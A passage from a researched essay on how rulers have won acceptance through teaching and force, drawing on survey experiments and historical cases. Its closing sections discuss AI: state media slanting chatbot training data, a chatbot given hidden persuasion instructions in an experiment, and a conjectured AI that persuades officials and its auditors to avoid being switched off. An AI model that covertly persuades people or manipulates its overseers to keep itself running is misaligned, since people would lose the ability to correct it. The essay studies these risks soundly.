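Chen and Yang argue that fear had not kept the other students away, since a small prize would hardly have overcome it. They think most students underestimated the value of foreign news because they had never read any. Similarly, the village women whom Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water only after someone told them their condition was unhealthy. But students may also have taken the newsletters as a sign that reading foreign news was safe, so fear could have played some part.

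Knowledge did not spread far on its own. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that at this rate, even if many more students had access, most others would remain uninformed unless something encouraged them to read the news.

Censors can accidentally provide that encouragement by blocking something people already enjoy. In September 2014 the government suddenly blocked Instagram. Many users found tools to get around the block, and some then used them to visit sites that had been blocked for years, such as Twitter.

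### Counting support without asking for it

When asked directly, about nine in ten Chinese people say they support or trust the central government. To estimate how many of them mean it, researchers have used list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list they support but not which ones. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Russia in January 2015. People who saw the names of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while people whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with the 86 per cent who said they did when asked directly. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so there was little sign that Russians were hiding their opposition.

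Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a much larger gap in China. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and a similar number that November. Over 90 per cent expressed support when asked directly, but list experiments put support at between 50 and 70 per cent, depending on the question. Fear also seemed far more common in the list experiment, where about 40 per cent of all respondents indicated that it would keep them from protesting. Of the people who said directly that they would not protest, 8 per cent gave fear as the reason.

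Other Chinese estimates vary widely. Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points in face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, but some of his statements were easy to check, and interviewers elsewhere have noticed people counting on their fingers, which gives their answers away. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), Robinson and Tannenberg found gaps of 16 to 22 points online. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang surveyed people in 2018, just after China abolished presidential term limits, and found that respondents exaggerated their support for this change more than their trust in the government.

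| Survey | What people supported or trusted | Asked directly (%) | List estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2012–13, face to face | Central government | 92 | 88 |
| China, 2018, online | Central government | 90 | 77 |
| China, 2018, online | Local government | 72 | 67 |
| China, 2018, online | Ending the presidential term limit | 60 | 37 |
| China, June 2020, online | Xi Jinping | 94 | 65–70 |
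| China, June 2020, online | China's system of government | 86 | just over 50 |
| Russia, January 2015 | Vladimir Putin | 86 | 81 |
| Russia, March 2021 | Vladimir Putin | 63 | 40–44 |
| Russia, March 2021 | Fidel Castro | 56 | 34 |

Fear may not explain the whole gap, because some people answer lists carelessly. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so 50 per cent of them will appear to be supporters, whatever they think. If 90 per cent of a population support the leader but a fifth of them answer at random, the estimate will be 82 per cent even if nobody lies.

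In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan (2021) checked for such mistakes by asking people in London and New Zealand whether they had voted and comparing their answers with official records. List experiments produced more errors overall than direct questions. They should do better on more dangerous subjects, where more people have a reason to lie. But random answers alone could explain Xi's result only if about three in five respondents had given them.

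People may also miss items on a longer list. Frye and colleagues tested this with Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, because Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him. In March 2021 his support was 22 points lower on the list than in direct answers, about the same gap as for Putin. If the gap measured only fear, Russians would have been about as afraid to criticise Castro as Putin. Frye and colleagues now warn against treating a gap as preference falsification without a test of this kind.

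Undercounting could therefore explain much of the gap in Chinese support. It cannot explain the answers about protest, because missed items would have made fear look rarer, and the list made it look more common. Carter, Carter and Schick regard their estimates of support as upper limits, since people who worry about online surveillance may also distrust a list. Such distrust could have raised the estimates, but undercounting would lower them.

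In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, a review of existing research, Truex (2025) concludes that support for the party is broad but far from the near-unanimity the party often claims. He adds that he has never seen a survey with an adequate sample of Tibetans or Uyghurs, so the research provides little evidence about the views of the people the party treats most harshly.

Some of the sincere support depends on prosperity, since people whose own incomes have grown tend to think better of the government. In Hume's terms, this is an opinion of interest. People who oppose the government do not always want democracy. Truex describes research by Haemin Jee and Tongtong Zhang, who estimate that 42 per cent of people oppose the current system, but that about half of these also reject multi-party democracy. Many of those who reject both owe their position to the state and fear that they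 would lose it under democracy.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Huang argues that even Chinese propaganda that seems too clumsy to persuade anyone can be useful to the government. A state that can fill every television channel with something people find ridiculous must be powerful, and people who notice this will hesitate to oppose it. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) compares this with Trajan's Column in Rome. Its carvings wind too high for anyone on the ground to follow, but Romans could still see that the emperor could afford to build it.

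Huang first looked for this effect among students taking compulsory political courses at a Chinese university. Only 8 per cent said they studied for the courses at all actively. Students who remembered more of the content were no more satisfied with the government than similar students who remembered less, but they were less willing to take part in dissent.

*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang 2018) reports an experiment with 598 internet users. Some read a gushing poem about Xi by an editor at the state news agency. Others read an attack on an outspoken property tycoon, or a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. On average, people who read any of these thought worse of the country and were keener to move abroad than people who read none, but they were also less willing to protest, by 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

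The respondents may only have become more careful about admitting that they would protest. But they still criticised the government in the same survey, so the propaganda had evidently not made them cautious about everything. In Huang's account, the government displays slogans to show that it can make people put up with them, whereas Havel's greengrocer displayed one to signal his own obedience.

Other propaganda does seem to persuade. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made realistic imitations of state news reports and found that viewers' opinions moved towards the policies in them, with effects lasting up to 48 hours. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, argue that television dramas and viral posts persuade by arousing emotions. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, note that propaganda in films, music and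 games has become more common, but that little is known about whether it reaches more people or changes how they feel about the government.

Huang's results are compatible with the textbook study. High school students have to master their politics textbooks for an important examination, and the books make claims a reader can believe, such as that officials follow the law. A sceptical reader finds much less to agree with in a poem praising Xi.

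### Blank paper and cameras

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, in the far west of China, killed at least ten people. Much of the city had been under COVID restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed these had kept residents from escaping, although officials denied it. Within days, crowds gathered in protest in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on many university campuses. Some people held up blank sheets of paper, which were widely understood as a protest but contained no words the police could quote.

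Most protesters wanted an end to the lockdowns, though some in Shanghai called for Xi and the party to step down. People across the country had lived under similar rules and heard about the same fire, so each could guess that others were angry too. An eclipse may have given rebels in Qing China a similar signal. No one can tell from the crowds how many people agreed with the boldest slogans, and hardly anyone could have measured that a week earlier.

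Official slogans may have helped some people to protest. *Doublespeak*, a study of propaganda during the pandemic, argues that slogans can show how firmly the central government supports a policy, which can embolden people to resist local officials in its name. Russian peasants had similarly appealed to the tsar against his officials. On 7 December the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions and quickly began using its propaganda to defend reopening instead. The virus was already spreading fast and the economy was suffering, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed to the decision.

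Some parts of China may have fewer protests today partly because past dynasties ruled them more closely. Bai, Li and Liu (2026), in *Historical Roots of Political Instability*, measured how close each county had been to the capitals of successive dynasties. Each additional century of exposure to strong central rule was associated with 2.4 per cent fewer protests against the government today. They found that present-day repression and public services explained little of this, and they attribute it mainly to a trust in the state that parents passed on to their children. However, Beijing was the capital for most of the last seven centuries and still is, so the influence of past governments is hard to separate from that of the present one.

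Local governments also respond to unrest by buying surveillance equipment. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) combined records of unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI and found that local governments bought more of it after protests nearby. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used the fact that people are more likely to protest in some kinds of weather. In places that had already bought more of the technology, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

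This finding is evidence about force, because a camera can make protest more dangerous without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Beraja and colleagues counted protests from news reports, so some of the apparent decline could be a decline in reporting. After the November 2022 demonstrations, police called people in Beijing who had been near the protests, apparently after tracing their mobile phones.

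## What the cases share and where they differ

In all nine cases rulers combined teaching with some kind of force, but they differed in what they taught and how widely the people they ruled came to believe it. The Beijing police who apparently traced protesters' phones in 2022 had much better tools than the patrols that searched slave cabins in the American South, but both worked alongside people who taught obedience.

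| Case | Belief taught | Main channel | Best evidence on what the ruled believed | Force behind it | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperors and English kings | Heaven or God chose the ruler | Examination books; parish sermons | Uprisings after eclipses; grief for Charles I | Armies and courts; fines for missing church | English king beheaded in 1649, monarchy restored in 1660; Chinese emperor abdicated in 1912 |
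| Caste in India | Birth reflects purity and past deeds | Ritual and village custom | Fieldwork among untouchables, who rejected their own rank more than ranking itself | Landowners' control of work and debt; mob violence | Untouchability illegal since 1950; caste persists |
| American slavery | God wants slaves to obey masters, who care for them | Sermons and spoken catechisms | Flight to the Union army | Whipping, sale and patrols | War and abolition, 1861–65 |
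| Colonial rule | Backward peoples need foreign rule to improve | Schools and law codes | Writings of the educated; little for anyone else | Armies, forced labour, jail without trial | Independence for most colonies by the 1970s |
| Women's subordination | Women should obey and live for others | Upbringing, law and religion | Surveys on wife-beating, before and after schooling or television | Violence at home; lack of property and wages | Women can vote almost everywhere; violence persists |
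| Workers under capitalism | Effort earns its reward, and no other system would work | Schools, churches and the press | Surveys showing inconsistent opinions | Need for wages; eviction, blacklists, sometimes soldiers | Capitalism continues, with votes and welfare |
| American war propaganda | The war is necessary and just | News and official publicity | Opinion polls on Iraq | Prison for dissent in 1918; very little in 2003 | Most Americans later called the Iraq invasion wrong |
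| Germany under Nazis and communists | Racial supremacy; then Marxism-Leninism | Schools, youth groups and broadcasting | Postwar surveys; unsigned questionnaires in 1988–89 | Camps and Gestapo; Wall, Stasi and Soviet troops | Defeat in 1945; collapse in 1989–90 |
| China since 1989 | The party saved the nation and made it rich | Schools and censored media | List experiments and the textbook study | Police, surveillance and, in 1989, the army | The party still rules |

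### Force behind the teaching

Belief management seldom worked without force. Many wives had no property and risked a beating if they disobeyed, and miners in the Clear Fork Valley could lose their jobs and their houses. The main exception is the United States before the invasion of Iraq, when Americans could oppose the war without going to prison and most still favoured it. In Beijing, too, students left foreign news unread when they had free access to it, and fear does not seem to have been the main reason. Because nearly every other ruler could also use force, it is hard to know what teaching would have achieved alone.

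Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many recent dictators have come closer to finding out. They counted political killings and prisoners under leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62 per cent had more than ten people a year killed for political reasons, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than a thousand political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent of those who took power in the 1970s to 16 per cent of the 2000s group. Fewer governments also had an official ideology. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, whom they consider a pioneer of the new style, recalled lecturing China's premier after the Tiananmen killings about how he had once ended a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and waiting.

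In their theory, a ruler may be competent or incompetent, and only an educated minority can tell which. If everyone else learns that a ruler is incompetent, they will overthrow him, so an incompetent ruler bribes or censors the minority and broadcasts good news to the rest. He needs people to think he governs well, not to worship him, and open brutality would spoil that impression. In *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool*, a 2022 interview with Review of Democracy, Treisman estimated that by 2015 more than 40 per cent of leaders in non-democracies ruled mainly in this way, and fewer than 20 per cent purely by fear.

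Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017 fit the theory. In autocracies, people with a university education approved of their leaders less than other people did, while in well-established democracies they approved more. Where governments controlled the press most tightly, educated people were almost 8 percentage points less likely to say that the media were free. But less educated people may also have been more afraid to criticise the government to an interviewer, and the Chinese list experiments suggest that such fear can affect answers.

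Adam Przeworski, who explained workers' consent as a bargain over investment, thinks the theory overstates the importance of information. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), he points out that poor peasants from Chongqing who now live in city flats on much higher incomes do not need propaganda to know they are better off. He knows of no case in which manipulating information saved a ruler who would otherwise have fallen. Guriev and Treisman do consider living standards, since the ruler in their model has to choose between spending on them and spending on censorship. But their data do not answer Przeworski's challenge, because they left out leaders who fell within five years. Their figures therefore show which methods survivors used, not how often those methods failed.

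The shift away from terror may also have been temporary. *The Return of Dictatorship* (Ekiert and Dasanaike, 2024) reports that of fifteen countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia that were partly or fully authoritarian in 2005, eight were absolute dictatorships by 2024. One of the eight was Russia, whose president, Vladimir Putin, was among Guriev and Treisman's main examples of the new style. In a 2025 article reprinted in the Macau Daily Times, Treisman accepted that such rulers may return to force in a crisis, as Putin had, and that China still relies on fear and surveillance.

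Guriev and Treisman treat propaganda largely as a substitute for repression. Talgatova (2026) notes that Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin argued in 2025 that rulers instead tend to increase both together. The historical cases fit the second view better. Creel's speakers toured American cinemas while prosecutors were jailing socialists, and Chinese censorship has grown alongside police surveillance. The University of Oxford's *Authoritarian tactics* summarises a study of 229 autocracies between 1946 and 2010, which found that media indoctrination and restrictions on civil liberties explained how long the regimes lasted better than other strategies did. This may be partly because a government that survives for decades has more time to take over the press.

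### Unavoidable or just

People who lived under the harshest rule seem to have stayed quiet more because they thought resistance would fail than because they thought the order was just. Slaves left when an army came near, and untouchables told anthropologists that they would starve if they refused to work. Przeworski, who lived under communism, recalls that most people in Poland opposed the government but believed the Soviet army would never let it fall. He thinks the number of opponents began to matter only once it was clear the Soviets would not intervene.

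Most of these people had judged their situation correctly, so what their rulers taught them explains little of their resignation. The Clear Fork miners may be an exception, although they had come to expect defeat because they had lost strikes, not because the company had taught them to.

The belief that change was impossible explains much less of people's acceptance where they got something they valued or where the ruler turned their hostility on someone else. Nearly half of Germans in the American zone still called National Socialism a good idea after it had lost all power over them. Many Chinese people sincerely credit the Communist Party with their prosperity. Most Americans who supported the invasion of Iraq thought it was right. Nearly half of Indian women told interviewers that a husband is sometimes justified in beating his wife. This is a judgement about what is just, although some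 of the women may have been reporting what their neighbours thought.

The Mandate of Heaven and the civilizing mission fit the generalization badly for another reason, since both doctrines allowed that the present arrangement could end.

### Schools and old prejudices

Nazi teaching had its clearest effect on people who were children at the time, especially in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Nazi radio increased hostility to Jews in towns with a history of massacring them and reduced it in some other towns. Most of the public already suspected Saddam Hussein of helping terrorists when American officials accused him of it.

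Being young was not enough to make people accept what they were taught. Chinese textbooks changed what students thought of officials but hardly affected how close they felt to ethnic minorities. In India and West Africa, colonial schools trained many of the people who later led the opposition. Kenyan girls whose schools offered scholarships became less willing to accept authority. Adults' views could change too, as those of village women in India did within a year or two of getting cable television. Many slaves felt contempt for the sermons on obedience they had heard since childhood. Nobody can compare children with adults in the case of English subjects, because preachers gave both the same message.

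Many rulers were nevertheless convinced they had to start with children. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that most European and Latin American children were in primary school before their countries became democracies, and asked why kings and oligarchs had paid for this. Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of her book, quotes her account of Prussia, where the king worried that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities. His advisers suggested giving village schools a separate curriculum that would be useless for getting a city job.

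Paglayan argues that rulers became more willing to pay for schools after a violent revolt frightened them. She collected enrolment figures for 40 countries from 1828 onwards and compared those that had a civil war with those that did not. In the twelve non-democracies that had a civil war, about 20 per cent of children were in primary school before it. Twenty years after the war began, enrolment was 11 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in peaceful countries.

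In Chile, rebels from the mining province of Atacama nearly defeated the government in 1859. A month after the war ended, the president told Congress that its most urgent task was to create schools that would correct the habits of the masses. Over the next two decades the government opened far more schools per person in Atacama than elsewhere, and few extra schools in provinces where it had beaten the rebels easily. The new curriculum required Christian doctrine, although Atacama's rebels had wanted the Church out of public affairs, so the schools were not a concession to them.

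This is good evidence of what the Chilean government wanted. The comparison between countries is weaker, because a civil war usually changes much else besides the rulers' view of education. The United States does not fit the pattern. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men there could vote before the states built their public school systems. Another review of Paglayan's book, the Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, calls her history powerful but says she may blame too much of what happens in today's classrooms on indoctrination. Paglayan does not claim that the schools made people obedient.

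*Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies* (Tetteh and Edgell, 2024) looks for signs that indoctrination worked in autocracies between 1950 and 2019. It uses ratings from several hundred country experts, who judged how much each government controlled its curriculum, textbooks and teachers and how much effort schools put into political education. Autocracies that scored higher had smaller protests for democracy and fewer movements to overthrow the government, and there was some evidence that they also had more demonstrations in favour of autocracy.

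Such schools may have persuaded their pupils. But pupils who believed none of the teaching may have assumed that their classmates believed it, or taken it as a sign of the state's strength, as Huang argues some Chinese people do. Tetteh and Edgell could not directly test which of these happened. A government that controls its teachers this closely probably also has enough police to stop a march. *Children of the State* uses changes in compulsory schooling in 15 European countries and comes closer to isolating persuasion. It reports that ideological teaching increased support for autocratic leadership.

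### Who believed most

Rulers and their helpers often believed the official doctrine more firmly than anyone else, as many slaveholders and French colonial governors did. In India, British officials accepted that untouchability was a religious custom while many untouchables were asking for help to escape it.

There are several exceptions. The Qing court's astronomers knew what caused eclipses and still took part in the ritual to save the sun. Ghulam Husain Khan served the British while describing how they were draining Bengal of its wealth. In Kenya and Ethiopia, more women than men told interviewers that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. Some Chinese people who owe their position to the state oppose the present system but fear democracy more.

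The evidence suggests that compulsory military service in East Germany, which included political lessons, also taught officials to fake loyalty. According to The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats*, officials who had served rose higher than those who had not. Faked loyalty may be enough for a ruler in ordinary times, but not when he needs officials to shoot.

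### Promises that critics could quote

Many of the cases support Scott's argument that rulers who claim to do good give their subjects grounds for complaint. Hungry crowds in Qing China demanded the relief that a good emperor owed them, and slaves defended garden plots and free Sundays as their due. The Indian National Congress quoted Queen Victoria's promises back to her government. Weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, most East Germans still said they wanted better socialism. Americans who believe that hard work should bring success can criticise an economy where it does not.

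Critics could make less use of a doctrine that contained no promises to the people it subordinated. Charles I's judges had to reject the idea that only God could judge a king, and Ambedkar's followers burned the *Manusmriti* because they could not use it to demand equality. Under Nazi racial doctrine, Jews had no claim on the state. A wife could complain that her husband was crueller than custom allowed, but that complaint presupposed his right to rule her.

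### The successes that left no trace

The sceptical findings come from a biased record. People who rebelled, fled, petitioned or ended up in court left evidence of what they thought. People whose rulers had completely convinced them had no reason to do any of these things, and if they could not write, their opinions may have left no trace.

Suppose that rulers tried to win acceptance in 100 societies and completely succeeded in 40. Of the 60 failures, 45 left evidence of revolts or petitions, but only 5 of the 40 successes left any record of what ordinary people believed. Historians would then have 50 societies to study, find acceptance in 5 of them, and conclude that such efforts succeed 10% of the time, when the actual rate was 40%.

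The same bias can affect the evidence within a single case. Many of the best-known accounts of slavery came from people who had escaped it, and Nussbaum met women in India who had already begun to organise. The choice of cases adds to this bias, because scholars seldom call an arrangement domination until somebody has objected to it.

Surveys avoid much of this bias because they include people who never protested. They have often found more acceptance than historians of revolt would expect, as with wife-beating in India or trust in officials among Chinese students. This would make sense if the older record had hidden many believers. But surveys come mostly from modern states, whose schools and broadcasters reach far more people than a plantation preacher could, so belief may have become more common. Some respondents also claim more acceptance than they feel because they are afraid.

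The historical record can hide opposition as well. Mencher pointed out that Untouchables may have rebelled without anyone recording it. Slaves who prayed in whispers were trying to leave no evidence. Most young East Germans professed Marxism-Leninism in the survey, and if Soviet troops had intervened in 1989, historians might now cite that result as proof that the teaching had worked. Przeworski argues that nobody can tell from the absence of protest whether people trust their government or fear it.

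The selection problem therefore weakens general claims more than findings about particular people. Large numbers of slaves fled to the Union army, even if the record missed many who were contented. But historians cannot conclude from slavery, untouchability and a few other well-documented cases that the ruled hardly ever believe in their rulers. Scott's argument is weakest when he generalises in this way.

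Complete success should also be easier to see after a ruler has gone, because real conviction should outlast him, and some has. In Taiwan, according to research that Tetteh and Edgell cite, people who spent longer under the Nationalists' school curriculum are more likely to support that party today. Germans born in the 1930s were still unusually antisemitic sixty years later, but only about one in ten held the most extreme views. If total conversion were common, researchers should have found larger effects than these in at least some fallen dictatorships. But they can look only where a ruler has fallen and people who lived under him are still alive to answer questions, which excludes most of history.

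## How AI could bring people to accept losing control

The rulers in the historical cases mostly had to rely on other people to spread their message. Jones needed missionaries, Creel needed volunteer speakers, and the Chinese government needs teachers. These helpers could disobey, as Anderson Edwards did when he told slaves to pray for freedom while his master couldn't hear. An AI chatbot can talk privately with millions of people at once and answer each person's objections, following instructions that its users never see.

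AI-shaped acquiescence is acceptance of domination that results from AI systems shaping what people believe, want or think possible. The ruler might be a government that uses AI, a company whose AI many people rely on, or AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Under any of these rulers, people might stop resisting for the same reasons that the tenants Amir, Bela and Dov kept paying their landlord. They might think the arrangement is just, think it cannot change, or find that they benefit from it.

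### Governments and the answers chatbots give

A government could influence chatbots without owning one by filling the web with its own news and censoring the rest. AI companies collect this text to train the language models behind chatbots. A citizen who asks a chatbot about the president could then get an answer close to the official view, with no sign of where it came from, so even someone who distrusts state television might believe it.

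Researchers have measured the early steps of this process. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

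They then gave a small language model extra training on the scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. When they asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After 64,000 articles, the answer was that China was a democratic country. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

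Commercial chatbots show a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared the answers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, but saw no difference on questions not about China. Waight and colleagues also tested 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated them on current models and found the main results held.

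The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people may write more warmly about their country in its own language even without censorship. The training experiment partly addresses this objection, but it used a small model, and companies do not reveal exactly how they train the large ones.

The evidence on which sources chatbots cite is more mixed. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined seven AI systems and found no overall preference for state media after adjusting for each outlet's traffic. But when people asked questions in their national language, the systems cited their country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. The risk may be greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8 per cent of the web text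 in Uyghur.

All these studies measured answers, but not how those answers affected readers. Chinese textbooks did make students trust officials more, so slanted chatbots would plausibly do the same, but this remains conjecture.

A government could also use AI to make resistance seem hopeless. If AI surveillance lets the police stop the first few protesters, the chain reaction in Kuran's model never starts. Everyone else sees no protests, and after some years people may no longer think of protest as possible. Or the government could use AI to make people comfortable. If AI ran hospitals, courts and benefits better than officials had, people might see little reason to demand a say in them. East Germans who could watch Western television were more content with a government they could not vote out. Good AI services might have the same effect, but this is a guess.

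### Companies and the assistants people rely on

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Users could hardly miss this, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation could instruct its chatbot to mention the costs of regulation slightly more often than the benefits. Users who trusted the chatbot might each become slightly less supportive of regulation, and as voters they might stop asking for limits on the company. If they already depended on its product for work, medical advice and friendship, they could not check the company's power or easily leave.

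Chatbots can persuade people who argue with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same models.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The strongest humans were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, and they moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

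AI seems to have been more persuasive than human debaters largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

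Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

A company whose chatbot talks to people every day could keep renewing the effect. Velez and colleagues tested this by building a chatbot platform, which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

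By the end, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Weekly surveys along the way detected no effect. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with other participants moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to reach the 64th percentile. Open argument shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

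The comparison is biased towards open argument, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day, hidden persuasion had about three times its average effect, but still less than a third of the effect of open argument.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten of these users never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded, so rarity doesn't fully explain the failure. A few passing sentences may be too weak to persuade. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.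 A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers if they could switch to another chatbot.

A biased assistant shifted opinions more when people raised the subject themselves. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a positive or a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

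This is good evidence that a company can't quickly convert the public on a chosen issue by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, or of a model that a company had trained to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study. For comparison, three years with new politics textbooks moved Chinese students' opinions roughly three to six times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved these voters.

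### Handing over judgment

Some people may stop relying on their own judgment without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

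Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, 100 million conversations could include tens of thousands of such cases. Some users asked the chatbot what to write to a partner, sent its words almost unchanged and came straight back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

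Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over that time, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave those cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train chatbots, so they could encourage dependence without intending to.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, which is often sensible. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could not see what users did afterwards. It also concerned private life, and someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters might still object strongly if it wrote their country's laws.

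### What an elite would do with cheap persuasion

The experiments test whether AI can change opinions, but not which opinions a ruler would want people to have. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for each policy and can pay to change public opinion. The more people it persuades at once, the more each additional person costs.

Suppose the elite values its preferred policy at 4, and moving support by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/100. If 60 per cent of people oppose the policy, the elite must raise support by 10 points to reach an even split, which is enough in the model. This costs 1, less than the policy is worth, so the elite does it. If 90 per cent oppose the policy, raising support by 40 points would cost 16, so the elite doesn't try. If AI cuts the cost to *x*²/500, the same 40 points cost only 3.2, and the elite gets its policy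 even when 90 per cent of people initially oppose it.

The elite also has a reason to keep people divided. Suppose 60 per cent support its present policy, persuasion still costs *x*²/100, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next year. If it does nothing now, it has an even chance of paying 1 next year, an expected cost of 0.5. If it spends 0.11 now to lower support to about 57 per cent, next year's expected cost falls to 0.22. Kunievsky calls this incentive a "polarization pull".

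Competition between elites can have the opposite effect, because two rivals who take turns in power may each try to push opinion so far to one side that the other will not pay to reverse it. At the original cost of persuasion, a rival in its last term would not try to reverse any majority above 70 per cent. Cheaper persuasion could therefore make a society either more divided or more united, depending on where opinion starts and who else holds power.

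Kunievsky's model assumes that an elite can pay to change people's opinions and that the changes last until the next decision. The experiments, however, suggest that most of the effect of one conversation disappears within months, and that it is still difficult to persuade people who have not chosen to argue. The people in the model also never consider whether the elite should rule. Still, the model shows how a majority could approve every policy and have little control, because the elite decides what the majority will approve.

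### Gradual disempowerment

An AI system that pursued its own ends would have good reason to keep people content while they could still switch it off. It could send officials persuasive reports in favour of giving it more responsibility. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such a system might also use persuasion on the people who audit it. People might think it reckless to overrule a system that had been right many times, and impossible to remove it once nobody else knew how to run the power grid. Meanwhile, they might be richer and healthier than ever. This is conjecture, since no AI system has ever ruled a population.

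*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system planning to take it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that use AI instead.

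In the past, beliefs and customs spread only through people, so a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write much of the news, music and advice, and pass ideas to one another, harmful ideas could spread without depending on the people they harm. AI companions could offer more patience and affection than most friends. Kulveit and colleagues also expect change to come too fast for societies to develop "cultural antibodies", as they slowly did against spam and online radicalisation.

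Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, but AI could reduce that need. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Automated police would not refuse orders, whereas those who declined to shoot protesters in Leipzig in 1989 effectively did. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

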